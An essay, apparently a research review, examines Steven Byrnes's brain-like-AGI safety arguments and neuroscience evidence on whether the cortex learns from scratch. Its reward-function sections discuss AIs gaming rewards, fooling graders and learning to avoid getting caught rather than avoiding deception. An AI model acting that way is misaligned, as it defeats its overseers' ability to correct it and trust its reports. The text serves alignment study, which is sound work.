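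His main example for Category A is curiosity. Byrnes thinks an AGI needs an innate drive to seek new information at the beginning, when it knows nothing. Once it knows a great deal, it may seek information because doing so has helped it before, and it no longer needs the drive. Curiosity alone might lead it to keep finding patterns in the shapes of clouds forever. He therefore suspects that it also needs a drive to attend to people, language or technology, much as newborn babies' brainstems seem to draw their attention to faces. He doesn't think these drives would be very hard to build. A drive to attend to language needs only a program that can detect whether a sound is speech, and such programs already exist.

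Category B includes hunger, disgust and the fear of spiders, but the social drives matter most for safety. Byrnes thinks they are the source of love, guilt and the sense of fairness. He infers from high-functioning sociopaths that general intelligence doesn't require these drives. Sociopaths can learn science, make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about what is honourable, without being moved by any of it. He grants that they have some social drives, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. Their example therefore shows that a general intelligence can lack the usual human concern for others, and so that an uncaring AGI is possible, but not that a general intelligence can lack all social drives.

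An AGI also would not pick up that concern just by observing people. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man, Ahmed, queuing for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns what Ahmed wants and what happens to people who queue, but will join the queue only if the observer wants ice cream too. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, especially those they admire, and Byrnes attributes this to their reward function.

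The bank-balance drive belongs to Category C. So does a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, which would be much more useful, but nobody knows how to write it. Byrnes expects AGI developers to take the shortest route, combining a reverse-engineered learner with the Category A drives and whatever Category C drives get results. They would turn to compassion only after the AGI was running, when there might be little time left. He wants researchers to work out the social drives first.

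His own hypothesis about compassion shows how much they would have to find out. *Reward Function Design* (2025) begins with fear of spiders. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in view, but has no direct way to detect one nearby and out of sight. If the animal received a negative reward only while it could see the spider, it would learn to close its eyes. So the brain needs a way to send the negative reward when the animal merely thinks a spider is near.

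Byrnes proposes that compassion works similarly. The brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When these together indicate that another person is present, a second circuit learns to recognise signs of a person in the activity of the cortex. When no one is present, this circuit stops learning but still responds to the signs it has learned. The thought of a distant friend in pain can therefore trigger a negative reward, and the brain doesn't learn to stop caring just because the friend is absent. Byrnes says that he would refuse to let an all-powerful being destroy a faraway planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. The thought of the aliens being destroyed would be unpleasant in the same immediate way as stubbing a toe.

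A programmer building an equivalent would have to know what the detectors respond to, when the second circuit learns, and what signals it triggers. These facts are algorithmic by the test of the software copy, since a copy that got them wrong would not produce compassion. Nobody can deduce them from the idea of compassion or from general principles of reinforcement learning, so researchers have to find them in the particular circuits that programmers would copy.

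Anatomy therefore matters here, as it doesn't for the reward argument. An AGI could run its version of the compassion circuit anywhere on a chip, but researchers have to know where in the brain to look for the original. Some are already looking in the hypothalamus. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. If human compassion depended mostly on innate circuits somewhere else, a search guided by Byrnes's map could miss them.

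Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He thinks the aim should be to imitate the brain's methods of teaching its learner, not to copy the brain exactly. He warns that even a perfect understanding of these methods might not carry over to a superintelligence. Byrnes is also cautious, because human social drives include jealousy and a desire for status, which few people would want in an AGI. He adds that an AGI might end up compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to people.

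### Will AGI be like a brain?

Marblestone writes that if large language models are enough to produce AGI, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain. Byrnes thinks they won't be enough. In January 2026 he wrote that they were not AGI, and proposed as a test whether an AI could found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human help. He has also contrasted the billions of dollars that companies spent on self-driving cars with the few days an ordinary person needs to learn to drive. A commenter replied that a person learning to drive already has more than a dozen years of experience of the world, and that people designed roads and cars to suit human abilities.

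A language model could fail the company test and still make major discoveries without human help, since making a discovery doesn't require running a business for years. But each such discovery would weaken the claim that language models can only rework what people have already written.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two ways. One is to imitate people. A language model that has learned to predict the next word can output its prediction, so it takes on human habits, including decent ones, without any reward. Humans can't imitate this way, because predicting the sound of someone's voice is a different task from moving one's own tongue. The other way is to search for actions that bring about a desired result, as reinforcement learners do. Byrnes thinks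 this leads to ruthlessness unless the designers find a way to prevent it.

Byrnes concludes that if language models keep getting their abilities mostly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence. Otherwise, developers will change them to get their abilities from pursuing results, and the danger will return. On this reasoning, a language model that makes major discoveries would be evidence that either imitation is more powerful than he thought, which would count against his theory, or the model already depends on more than imitation, which would mean that the reward argument applies to language models as well.

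Commenters on Byrnes's post raised an intermediate possibility. One argued that people invent things without being ruthless, so a model trained to imitate people and then improved by reinforcement might become inventive and keep its human-like goals. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To produce new sciences there, as humanity did, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this could work only by keeping what achieves results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. He may be right about the thousands of years, but the thought experiment leaves open how models will behave after a few years of such training, when much of the human influence may remain.

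If AGI came from language models, the three inferences would be affected differently. The difficulty forecast would become irrelevant, because nobody would need to reverse-engineer the cortex first. The proposal to copy human social drives would remain useful to developers who trained their models with rewards. The reward argument would hold only in part. One premise would still be true, because a language model starts from random parameters and builds an unlabelled world model. But it gets some of its aims from the text it imitates, so its aims depend less on a reward function than Byrnes's argument assumes. How much less depends on how much reinforcement learning it goes through.

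### Must programmers write the rewards by hand?

The reward argument seems to assume that programmers write what they want in code, as they do for chess, but developers of language models generally don't. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already proposed learning the reward function from users' feedback. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many examples of good and bad responses and train a second network, the reward model, to score new ones. As a commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out, developers now also describe in plain language how a model should behave and have another language model grade responses against that description.

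David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton have proposed something similar for agents that learn mostly from their own experience. Byrnes quotes their plan at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to correct the network over time.

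Byrnes replies that an AI could raise its step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise forever. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the AI a reason to force the user to give good feedback. A network that chose among a hundred such measurements would not help if all the possible combinations were dangerous. He adds that programmers still have to write the code by which a reward function learns, so he thinks a learned reward function changes the form of the problem without removing it.

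This reply is less convincing when the grader understands language. Programmers can tell the grader to penalise dishonesty, a concept it learned in its own training. They are then pointing to a learned concept, although it is in the grader and not in the AI being trained. This counts against the reward argument's claim that programmers can't point to learned concepts.

Byrnes's second argument doesn't depend on the missing labels. A penalty for lying takes effect only when the grader notices the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he applies this to every reward function that depends only on what an AI does and not on what it thinks. If an AI can fool a human observer, he argues, it can also fool a network trained on human observers' judgements. Such networks are known to give strange scores to inputs unlike their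 training examples, and a reinforcement learner will find and exploit those inputs. One could penalise all unfamiliar behaviour, but that would also stop the AI from having new ideas.

Byrnes argues that punishing an AI for the lies its grader catches would teach it to want not to get caught, rather than to dislike lying in general. He gives the example of a prisoner who has been harshly punished for a few failed escapes. If the guards disappeared and the gate stood open, the prisoner would still walk out, because he has only learned to avoid failed escapes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said he is most optimistic about rewards that get smarter along with the AI in training. Byrnes grants that this might keep small deceptions from growing into large ones, but he thinks the AI would still learn to want not to get caught, because no grader catches everything.

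Existing systems provide some support for the worry. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which language models trained by reinforcement exploited loopholes in their rewards. This falls far short of plotting an escape, and Byrnes agrees that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't produce an AI that does that. He attributes this to how weak the reinforcement learning is. Developers limit how far it can change the model, because otherwise the model may end up repeating a word like "bean" over and over.

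Learned rewards therefore weaken one premise of the reward argument, that programmers can't name what they want, but another premise still supports its conclusion. Even if programmers can name what they want, they may be unable to detect every case in which the AI does something else. Both premises concern what a reward function can pick out, so the objection from learned rewards is functional and has no bearing on whether the brain computes its own rewards in the hypothalamus.

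### Do the details of the learning algorithm matter for safety?

Byrnes gives the learning algorithms much less attention than the rewards. He says in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* that the details of these algorithms are very helpful for making AI powerful but "minimally helpful for making it safe". He wishes that people would stop trying to work them out until safety research has made much more progress.

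A commenter on the series disagreed, arguing that if researchers knew how the brain learns, they might be able to design training that leads artificial networks to develop human-like goals. An artificial network given a baby's experiences might not form the same circuits as the baby, because the two learn by different rules. Artificial networks generally improve in small steps, each based only on how nearby changes to the parameters would affect performance. If the brain searches quite differently, it may arrive at structures that the usual training methods never reach, possibly including human-like motives.

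Byrnes answered that by the time anyone understood the brain's learning algorithms in such detail, hundreds of groups would be close to building dangerous AGI, so safety work that needs those details has to wait until the last moment. He added that this is no reason to hurry, because bringing that moment forward by some number of years would be like having all the safety researchers hibernate for that long, when they could have been working on problems that don't need the details. The commenter replied that he didn't need all the details, and that it would already help to know whether the brain uses some variant of the small-step method or something else entirely.

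Byrnes's answer is about when to do the research, and it could be right even if the learning algorithm has a large effect on an AGI's aims. His own work suggests that the effect is large. In his hypothesis about compassion, people go on caring about absent friends because one circuit stops learning when nobody is there. If that circuit never stopped learning, they would gradually stop caring, even with the same detectors and rewards. In a comment under *Reward Function Design*, he says that how a trained agent relates to its reward function depends on the details of the learning algorithm. An objection to his account of how the brain learns can therefore affect what he infers about an AGI's aims, even if he is right about where the rewards come from.

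## What "learning from scratch" claims, and at which level

A newborn gains little from being able to recall memories, because it has hardly any. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes describes the whole cortex, striatum and cerebellum as special kinds of memory module, which also need to accumulate content before they are useful. By his definition, a part that learns from scratch initially produces outputs that help the animal no more often than chance.

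He often writes that such a part is useless at birth, but he admits in a footnote that this is an oversimplification. A fetus can already learn from sounds, from its own movements and from the state of its body, and a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. An ability that appears early may therefore still be learned.

### What can be innate in such a learner

The definition limits only how useful the outputs are before learning. Evolution can still supply the learning rule, which determines how connections change, and the inference rule, which determines what output to send given what the system has learned. It can also supply the architecture (the large-scale wiring plan) and set the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The hyperparameters may differ between areas of cortex, change as the animal grows up, or shift from moment to moment in response to chemicals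 such as acetylcholine.

Byrnes therefore now rejects the phrase "blank slate", which he used in 2020. A convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, shows how much can be built in before any learning. Each of its units takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same detectors to every patch. This gives it a strong inductive bias towards local patterns that can appear anywhere in the image, but with random weights it still can't distinguish a cat from a car.

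Byrnes says that even 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch. That many algorithms would undermine the difficulty forecast, because engineers might have thousands of them to work out. But he thinks every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm with different settings, and he treats this uniformity as evidence for learning from scratch. If the same algorithm handles both vision and language, the difference between them has to come largely from what each area has learned.

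### Evolved, learned and merely changeable

Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for producing one. A learner that starts from scratch could find out how by trial and error. Every bird of the species might end up singing the song that evolution favoured. We would then be right to call the song innate, even though each bird had to learn it. Real songbirds may work somewhat like this. Byrnes cites a 2016 finding by Gadagkar that some of their dopamine neurons signal the quality of a song to the circuits that control singing. Byrnes doesn't know how the bird's brain judges the song.

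In *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy* (2025), the psychologist Laith Al-Shawaf argues that when people hear that a behaviour evolved, they wrongly conclude that it involves no learning and is present from birth. Rats, for example, have evolved feeding habits that make learning possible. They eat only a little of any new food, avoid trying two new foods in one meal, and wait a long time before eating again, so a rat that falls ill can tell which food was to blame.

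Al-Shawaf also describes infant vervet monkeys, which give the eagle alarm to various birds but never to snakes, and later learn to use it only for eagles. Their first calls are better than chance, so some part of a vervet's brain doesn't learn from scratch. Byrnes can accept this, because his definition applies to parts of a brain and not to whole behaviours. One part could supply the rough categories while another learned to refine them.

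Plasticity is a much broader notion, covering any lasting change that particular conditions trigger in the brain. Ordinary software such as a video game can update a variable for the player's health without learning how to do anything, and Byrnes puts a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that in effect counts won fights in the same category. A counter may need only one adjustable number, and it is hard to say what scaling it up would mean, whereas a learner may have millions and would probably work better with more. Byrnes allows that there is a grey area between the two in principle. The same chemical change at a synapse could serve either, so a researcher who knew only the chemistry couldn't tell which kind of system the synapse belonged to.

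### When is a brain initialized?

An artificial neural network has a definite starting point, just before training begins. Jan, a commenter on Byrnes's post, asked what the corresponding moment is in a brain. It could be the formation of the neural tube in the embryo, the appearance of the first synapses, the end of synaptic pruning, birth or, Jan suggested, after college graduation. Wiring and learning overlap because activity in a young circuit strengthens some connections, removes others and adds new ones, which slightly changes the circuit's later activity. Jan concluded that calling a given change initialization or refinement is a matter of taste.

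Jan also doubted that evolution would leave useful content out of the cortex. Visual scenes have contained edges for as long as animals have had eyes, so an animal born with edge detectors would have a head start. Byrnes replied that evolution may be unable to provide such a head start in some parts of the brain. Granule cells, for example, seem to combine incoming signals at random, which makes similar patterns of input easier to tell apart. If the combinations are random, the genome can't specify what each granule cell will respond to, and the neurons that receive these cells' signals have to learn how to use them.

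The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, or less than a sixth of a bit per cell. A short instruction could still lay down a regular pattern across billions of cells, so the figure rules out only a plan that specifies each connection individually. Better evidence comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which differ in how similar cells are wired. Jan conceded the point for the cerebellum and the fruit fly but not for the cortex, citing recordings from animals with no visual experience.

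Jan also objected that learning from scratch is computationally intractable. Byrnes answered that he had programmed a convolutional network with random initial weights and run it on his laptop. Jan then made the weaker claim that an animal has too much to learn, and too little time, to manage without a head start. Poggio had made a similar point in 2012, writing that good learning algorithms alone cannot explain how effectively people learn, and that people must also have "a huge platform of knowledge and priors".

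Even if the brain needs a head start, that head start need not be in its initial weights. Jan came to agree that inductive bias can lie in the learning rule, the architecture or the initial weights, and Byrnes denies only that the initial weights hold useful content. Jan also thought that a machine might combine learning from scratch with general intelligence, but that it wouldn't work like a brain. If Jan is right about that, the objection is no obstacle to building an AGI that learns from scratch.

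### Byrnes's test, and a way round it

Byrnes proposed a test that doesn't require picking a date in the life of an embryo. He imagines code that does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reason, and asks, "Might that code look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm?" The reason here is a computational explanation, such as that one process searches a certain space of possibilities while another parses sentences. It leaves out synapses and the stages of brain development. He expects code built on the same principles to need no more data than the cortex does, and to make the same types of mistakes in the same situations.

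The test puts the claim at the algorithmic level, and a program has a definite start even if a brain doesn't. Jan replied that this was cognitive science, which needs a different kind of argument, in which someone proposes an abstract system, demonstrates that it can do what a mind does, and then finds its components in the brain. Jan thought Byrnes had skipped the demonstration. This criticism is fair, because the test makes the claim clearer but can't provide evidence for it until somebody writes the code.

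Jan's other reply is harder to answer. If the initial weights must contain no innate content, evolution can put that content in the learning rule, and the rule's first step can set every weight to its adult value. In Jan's more realistic example, a network in which every unit receives every input can become a convolutional one if many of its connections are set to zero. A row of 100 pixels and 100 units has 10,000 connections, and if each unit keeps only those to its three nearest pixels, about 300 remain. One can describe the missing 9,700 as part of the architecture, or as weights that go to zero at the first step and stay there. Jan therefore couldn't see what Byrnes gained by assuming that the initial weights contain no bias.

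### Three ways to end up doubling

A learner with one weight, w, shows what is wrong with the definition. It receives a number x and outputs wx. The correct output, y, is always 2x.

Learner (a) starts with a weight of 0.3, a random draw that could just as easily have been −0.3. After each example it corrects the weight in proportion to its error:

w ← w + αx(y − wx)

Suppose α is 0.5 and x is always 1, so the right answer is 2. The first error is 1.7, and w rises to 1.15. The next error is 0.85, and w rises to 1.575. Each example halves the error.

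Learner (b) uses the same rule but has a weight of 2 at birth. It is correct from the start, so it doesn't learn from scratch.

Learner (c) starts at 0.3 like (a), but its rule is w ← 2, whatever x and y are. Its first output is as poor as that of (a), but its outputs are perfect after one step. If we count this rule as a learning rule, (c) meets Byrnes's definition, because its outputs start out useless and the rule makes them useful within its lifetime. But evolution supplied the 2, as it did for (b).

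(a) and (c) behave differently when the task changes. If the right answer becomes 3x, (a) moves to 3 and (c) stays at 2. If the answers are random numbers that average zero, (a) drifts around zero and never becomes useful, while (c) still doubles its input. The definition should therefore also require that the useful content come from the learner's input. The usual meaning of "learning" in psychology, which Al-Shawaf gives as a lasting change in knowledge or behaviour "as a result of experience", already implies something close to this. Like the growth of teeth, the change in (c) is not a result of experience.

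Some learners fall between (a) and (c). For x = 1, a rule could pull the weight towards the data and towards 2 at the same time:

w ← w + α(y − w) + β(2 − w)

If α and β are equal and small, and the right answer is 3, the weight settles at 2.5, halfway between the value the data support and the value evolution set. A real piece of cortex could work this way, so a part of the brain may learn from scratch only to some degree.

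The learner's input has to include signals from the rest of the brain for the songbird to count as learning from scratch. The bird's standard for a good song is innate, but it is applied outside the learner, which receives the results as a signal. This definition suits the reward argument, which depends on the genome not encoding, and the programmer not knowing, where the learner will store a concept. If evolution built a concept into particular neurons, as it built the 2 into (b) and (c), it could also connect a reward to those neurons. But when a concept comes from input, learning determines where it is stored, even if evolution shaped the input.

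Byrnes can therefore answer Jan, but only with the extra clause. It helps his argument that the content comes from input, because then the content has no label. Keeping innate content out of the initial weights would not help if the learning rule then wrote it in. The difficulty forecast is the same whether evolution put an ability in the weights or in the rule, because engineers would have to copy it either way.

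### A question that Marr's levels leave out

Once (a) has finished learning, all three learners double numbers by multiplying them by a stored weight of 2, and they could run on identical chips. Marr's questions about the goal, the procedure and the physical form have the same answers for each. The learners differ in their history, specifically in where the 2 came from.

*Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology* (Al-Shawaf, 2024) compares Marr's levels with the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, how it develops within a lifetime and how it works. The computational level roughly matches what a behaviour is for, and the algorithmic and implementational levels together cover how it works. The questions about evolution and development have no exact counterpart in Marr. Learning from scratch is mostly about development,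 but Tinbergen's question about development is too broad to capture it, because (a) and (c) both acquire the 2 within a lifetime.

Poggio called the absence of learning from *Vision* a "surprising omission". His revised list has five levels, with evolution at the top, followed by learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware. He argued that a description of how a system learns, and of the assumptions it starts with, may be deeper and more useful than a description of what it has learned. An engineer who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects doesn't have to understand the algorithm the machine learns. Likewise, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines wouldn't need to understand their learning algorithms.

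Poggio's list only partly separates the three learners. It has separate places for the 2 that (b) inherited and the 2 that (a) learned. But it puts learning and development together, so it doesn't separate (a) from (c), which any account of learning from scratch has to do.

Poggio printed two replies from colleagues at the end of his report and granted that their alternatives might be logically better than his own list. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just one learning algorithm. If so, "evolution" and "learning" are different answers to a question at the algorithmic level. He also couldn't see how anyone could completely describe a system at the "learning" level, or add such levels without radically changing what "level" means. Leibo seems right, because Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same machine, whereas saying that a machine learned to double numbers describes how it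 came to be that way.

Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on vision, suggested keeping the three levels and applying them to learning separately. In a theory of vision, the computational level covers problems such as recognising shapes, and the other two levels cover algorithms and cortical mechanisms. The three levels for learning are the mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms and the cortical mechanisms that carry them out.

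Nishihara's proposal fits the claim best. A learner here is a system that takes in examples and produces a weight. For (a), the computational problem is to find the weight that fits the examples. The algorithm is to start at a random value and correct it by a fraction of each error. The implementation may be a synapse or a chip. Learner (b) has the same problem but a different starting value, so it differs from (a) at the algorithmic level. Learner (c) produces 2 whatever the examples are, so it isn't solving the problem of fitting them, and it differs from (a) at the computational level. Learning from scratch is therefore a functional claim with a computational part, that the content comes from input, and an algorithmic part, that the learner starts out useless.

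Hamrick and Mohamed in effect follow Nishihara when they put DQN's learning rule at the algorithmic level. Poggio has more or less kept to his own proposal. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* (2021), he doubts that the levels strictly apply to the brain and wants researchers to study all of them together. But in January 2026 he still spoke of learning as the fourth level, in Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*.

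Growth can also be analysed at three levels. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (Brückner and Tkačik, 2025) describes the embryo's computational problem as turning identical cells into the same pattern of different cell types every time, despite random fluctuations in the signals that the cells receive. In one step of an algorithm for this, a cell responds only when a signal passes a threshold, and networks of genes implement that step. We can therefore analyse the growth that wires a cortex and the learning that adjusts it as two processes, even if both change the same synapse in the same week. Jan's question about when a brain is initialized may have no answer, but Byrnes only needs to know how much of the useful content depends on input.

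The waves of activity that sweep across a young mammal's retinas before its eyes open are still hard to classify. Byrnes suggests that they could serve as fake sensory data for the cortex to learn from. If so, they would count as input, and a cortex that acquired its first edge detectors from them would still be learning from scratch. A cortex that acquired the same detectors without any such activity would be like learner (c).

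## Evidence that the cortex is wired before experience

Byrnes says the cortex starts out with nothing useful in its connections, but many neuroscientists think evolution sets some of those connections in advance. This objection applies at the algorithmic level, because a learner's starting state is part of its procedure. Byrnes also couldn't answer it by reassigning a small region from one subsystem to the other, because the cortex makes up most of his Learning Subsystem.

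Most of the evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. A typical neuron there fires most when an edge at one particular angle crosses its patch of the visual field. Neuroscientists call this orientation selectivity, and they measure it by comparing the neuron's response to its preferred angle, P, with its response at right angles to that, O:

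(P − O) / (P + O)

A neuron that fires eight times for a vertical edge and twice for a horizontal one scores 0.6. A neuron that fires equally often for both edges scores 0.

### Edge detectors in animals that have never seen

Ko, Mrsic-Flogel and Hofer (2014), in *Emergence of Feature-Specific Connectivity in Cortical Microcircuits*, kept six mice in complete darkness from just before their eyes opened until they were about three weeks old. They showed the mice stripes drifting in eight directions and recorded the neurons' responses. The average selectivity score was 0.68, compared with 0.66 in mice of the same age raised in normal light. In mice whose eyes had only just opened, it was already 0.61.

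Closed eyelids let some light through, so young animals might get a little visual experience before their eyes open. The review *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* describes ferrets kept in the dark from before the age at which light through the lids could produce any response. Their neurons were still orientation-selective. Kittens deprived of vision in both eyes for their first three weeks also develop normal maps of preferred orientation across the cortex, according to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, although the maps deteriorate if the deprivation lasts longer.

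Other properties of the cortex need vision to develop. In cats and ferrets, neurons start to prefer one direction of movement only after the animal begins to see. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports that the ferret's inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, become orientation-selective only after the eyes open.

Averaging responses over many showings can also make the inexperienced cortex look more capable than it is. Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues (2022), in *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*, opened ferrets' eyes a few days early and measured the cortex's response to each showing of striped images separately. The responses were strong and well organised, but the same stripes produced a very different pattern of activity each time, and the pattern changed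 during a single showing of four or five seconds. The cortex's preference for particular angles was weak, and it was clear only in the average over many showings. After several days of normal vision, the same stripes produced nearly the same pattern every time.

A ferret has to react to what it sees now, so it can't average its responses over dozens of showings. At this stage, its visual cortex was close to the useless starting state that Byrnes describes. But the response patterns matched from one showing to the next slightly better than chance, so evolution could have supplied some of their structure.

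### Retinal waves as training data

Jan, the commenter who pressed Byrnes on initialization, cited recordings from animals without visual experience. Byrnes asked whether the result would hold if the animals had also had no retinal waves. Researchers have seen these waves of spontaneous activity in turtles, chicks, mice, ferrets, cats and monkeys.

During a wave, neighbouring retinal cells fire at almost the same moment, while distant ones fire at different times. A learning rule that strengthens connections from cells that fire together could therefore sort the incoming fibres into a map of the retina, without any gene specifying which fibre is which. If the whole retina fired at once, the timing would not distinguish neighbouring cells from distant ones.

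The beta-2 knockout mouse lacks one part of a receptor for the chemical acetylcholine, on which the early waves of retinal activity depend. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that very large groups of its retinal cells fire almost simultaneously. The map of the visual field is then less precise in the superior colliculus, in the thalamus (the relay between eye and cortex) and in the visual cortex. Fibres from the two eyes, which normally end in separate zones, stay more mixed. Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, found that the mutants' retinas lose their selectivity for horizontal movement but keep it for vertical movement, whereas mice raised without visual experience keep both.

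Jan mentioned this mouse to show how much the early wiring matters, but it seems to support Byrnes more, because wiring that followed a genetic plan regardless of activity should survive scrambled waves. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* describes a more informative variant of the experiment, in which researchers removed the receptor part only from the retina. The waves became small, so that neighbouring cells still fired together but distant cells in the same eye did not. The map was normal in the part of the superior colliculus that serves one eye, but the two eyes' fibres failed to separate. A learner would produce just this result, because it can work out which cells are neighbours from small waves but needs large ones to work out which cells belong to the same eye.

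The knockout mouse is an imperfect test, however. *Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* reports recordings of robust waves in both of the strains that other laboratories had used. The mutation also changes the activity of genes involved in cell adhesion, according to *Mouse Mutants for the Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor ß2 Subunit*, and this might affect wiring directly. The superior colliculus poses a further difficulty for Byrnes, who places it in his Steering Subsystem. If refinement by waves counts as learning in the cortex, it should count as learning in the superior colliculus too.

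Experiments on ferrets provide separate evidence that the young cortex learns what to respond to from whatever activity reaches it. In *An early phase of instructive plasticity*, researchers opened the eyes of four ferrets early and trained them on an artificial, scrambled pattern. All four became more selective for that pattern. Around the natural time of eye opening, experience began to help the circuit mature without determining what it would prefer. The cortex is thus most impressionable at an age when its input would normally come from spontaneous activity and dim light through the eyelids.

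The hardest result for Byrnes to explain appears in *Neuronal activity is not required for the initial formation and maturation* (2015), which describes how researchers genetically silenced neurons in the visual cortex, part of the learner, throughout development. The neurons still became orientation-selective, and only later changes in their selectivity depended on spontaneous activity. Many proposed learning rules require the receiving neuron to fire, so these neurons could hardly have used them. The retina could still fire, so waves of retinal activity may have organised the fibres on their way to the cortex. Even then, the cortical neurons would have received their initial selectivity from those fibres without having learned it.

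Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, used an anaesthetic to block nerve impulses throughout the bodies of zebrafish from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day, the period in which the brain forms. Zebrafish normally turn to follow moving stripes, which keeps them in place in a stream. Immediately after the researchers washed out the drug, 55 per cent of the fish's turns were in the correct direction. The figure rose to 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary fish.

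This rise probably came from the anaesthetic wearing off rather than from fast learning. If the fish had been learning, their neurons should have responded to any movement at first and become selective later. Instead, the neurons preferred one direction as soon as they responded at all, just as they did in fish that had spent only an hour in the drug.

The experiment shows that growth alone can wire a working visual circuit with thousands of cells. It is weak evidence about the cortex, because the recordings came from the tectum (the fish's superior colliculus), a neighbouring region and the hindbrain, where Byrnes expects innate circuits. But it removes one reason to believe him about the cortex, which is that precise tuning is too intricate for genes to produce without practice.

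These results suggest that the visual cortex gets a rough selectivity for edges from growth and needs activity to make it precise and reliable. The strict version of Byrnes's claim, that the cortex starts with no useful content, is probably false for this area. A weaker version, that most of the useful content comes from input, fits the results well.

### Sister neurons and ready-made sequences

Jan also cited work on neurons that descend from the same parent cell in the embryo. *TBR2 coordinates neurogenesis expansion and precise microcircuit organization via Protocadherin 19* describes a test of whether these neurons are more likely to connect with each other than with unrelated neighbours. Researchers record from four neighbouring cells at once, two related and two unrelated, then make one fire and look for a response in the other three.

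Related excitatory neurons connect more often than their cell types would predict, and they tend to respond to similar visual stimuli, according to *Mechanisms Underlying Target Selectivity for Cell Types and Subcellular Domains*. *Cell type composition and circuit organization of clonally related excitatory neurons* reports that relatives are more likely to connect vertically, between layers of the cortex, but not sideways within a layer.

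Initial connections in the cortex are therefore not completely random. But a rule such as "connect to your relatives in other layers" specifies only architecture. It makes the neurons in a family likely to share a preference, but does not determine whether that preference is for vertical or horizontal edges. Byrnes allows any amount of innate architecture, so the evidence would count against him only if a family's ancestry determined what its members respond to. The same study found that each family contains a random sample of cell types, which makes it less likely that each family evolved for a particular job.

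The most publicised recent evidence comes from brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Organoids form layers and working synapses but have no eyes, ears or body. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) placed slices of human organoids on a chip that can record from 1,024 of its 26,400 sites at once. The neurons fired together in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. In each of eight organoids, some neurons (28 per cent on average) fired at least twice in every burst, and their firing peaked in much the same order from burst to burst. In one organoid, the researchers followed the sequence through 46 bursts in three minutes.

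Similar sequences appeared in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice. Shuffling the timing of the recorded impulses removed the sequences, so the neurons' firing rates alone don't explain them. The sequences were also missing from mouse cortical cells that had been separated and regrown as a flat layer, where the wiring is close to random, so the normal growth of the tissue seems to matter.

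UC Santa Cruz titled its 2025 press release *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world*. The experiment doesn't support the phrase "for understanding the world", because nobody showed that a sequence stood for anything or would help an animal do anything. Organoids are also active. One on the chip was eight months old, so its neurons had had plenty of time to alter one another's connections by firing. The preprint attributed the sequences to an "innate preconfigured architecture" that arises as neurons are born. In the published abstract, van der Molen and colleagues dropped the word "innate" and wrote more broadly of neurodevelopment, which leaves room for such changes.

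In the third week after birth, a mouse's hippocampus produces firing sequences that resemble those it will later produce when the mouse runs along a track, and further experience in that week doesn't improve them. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki compares such patterns to a dictionary of nonsense words. In his view, experience gives meaning to patterns that already exist.

Byrnes does not dispute this. In a comment under *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he compares it to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning. According to this hypothesis, a large random network contains some small networks that happen to suit the task, and training succeeds by finding and strengthening them. These small networks, called winning tickets, exist before training, but nobody can tell which they are. The same is true of nonsense words that have not yet acquired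 a meaning.

### How much wiring fits in a genome?

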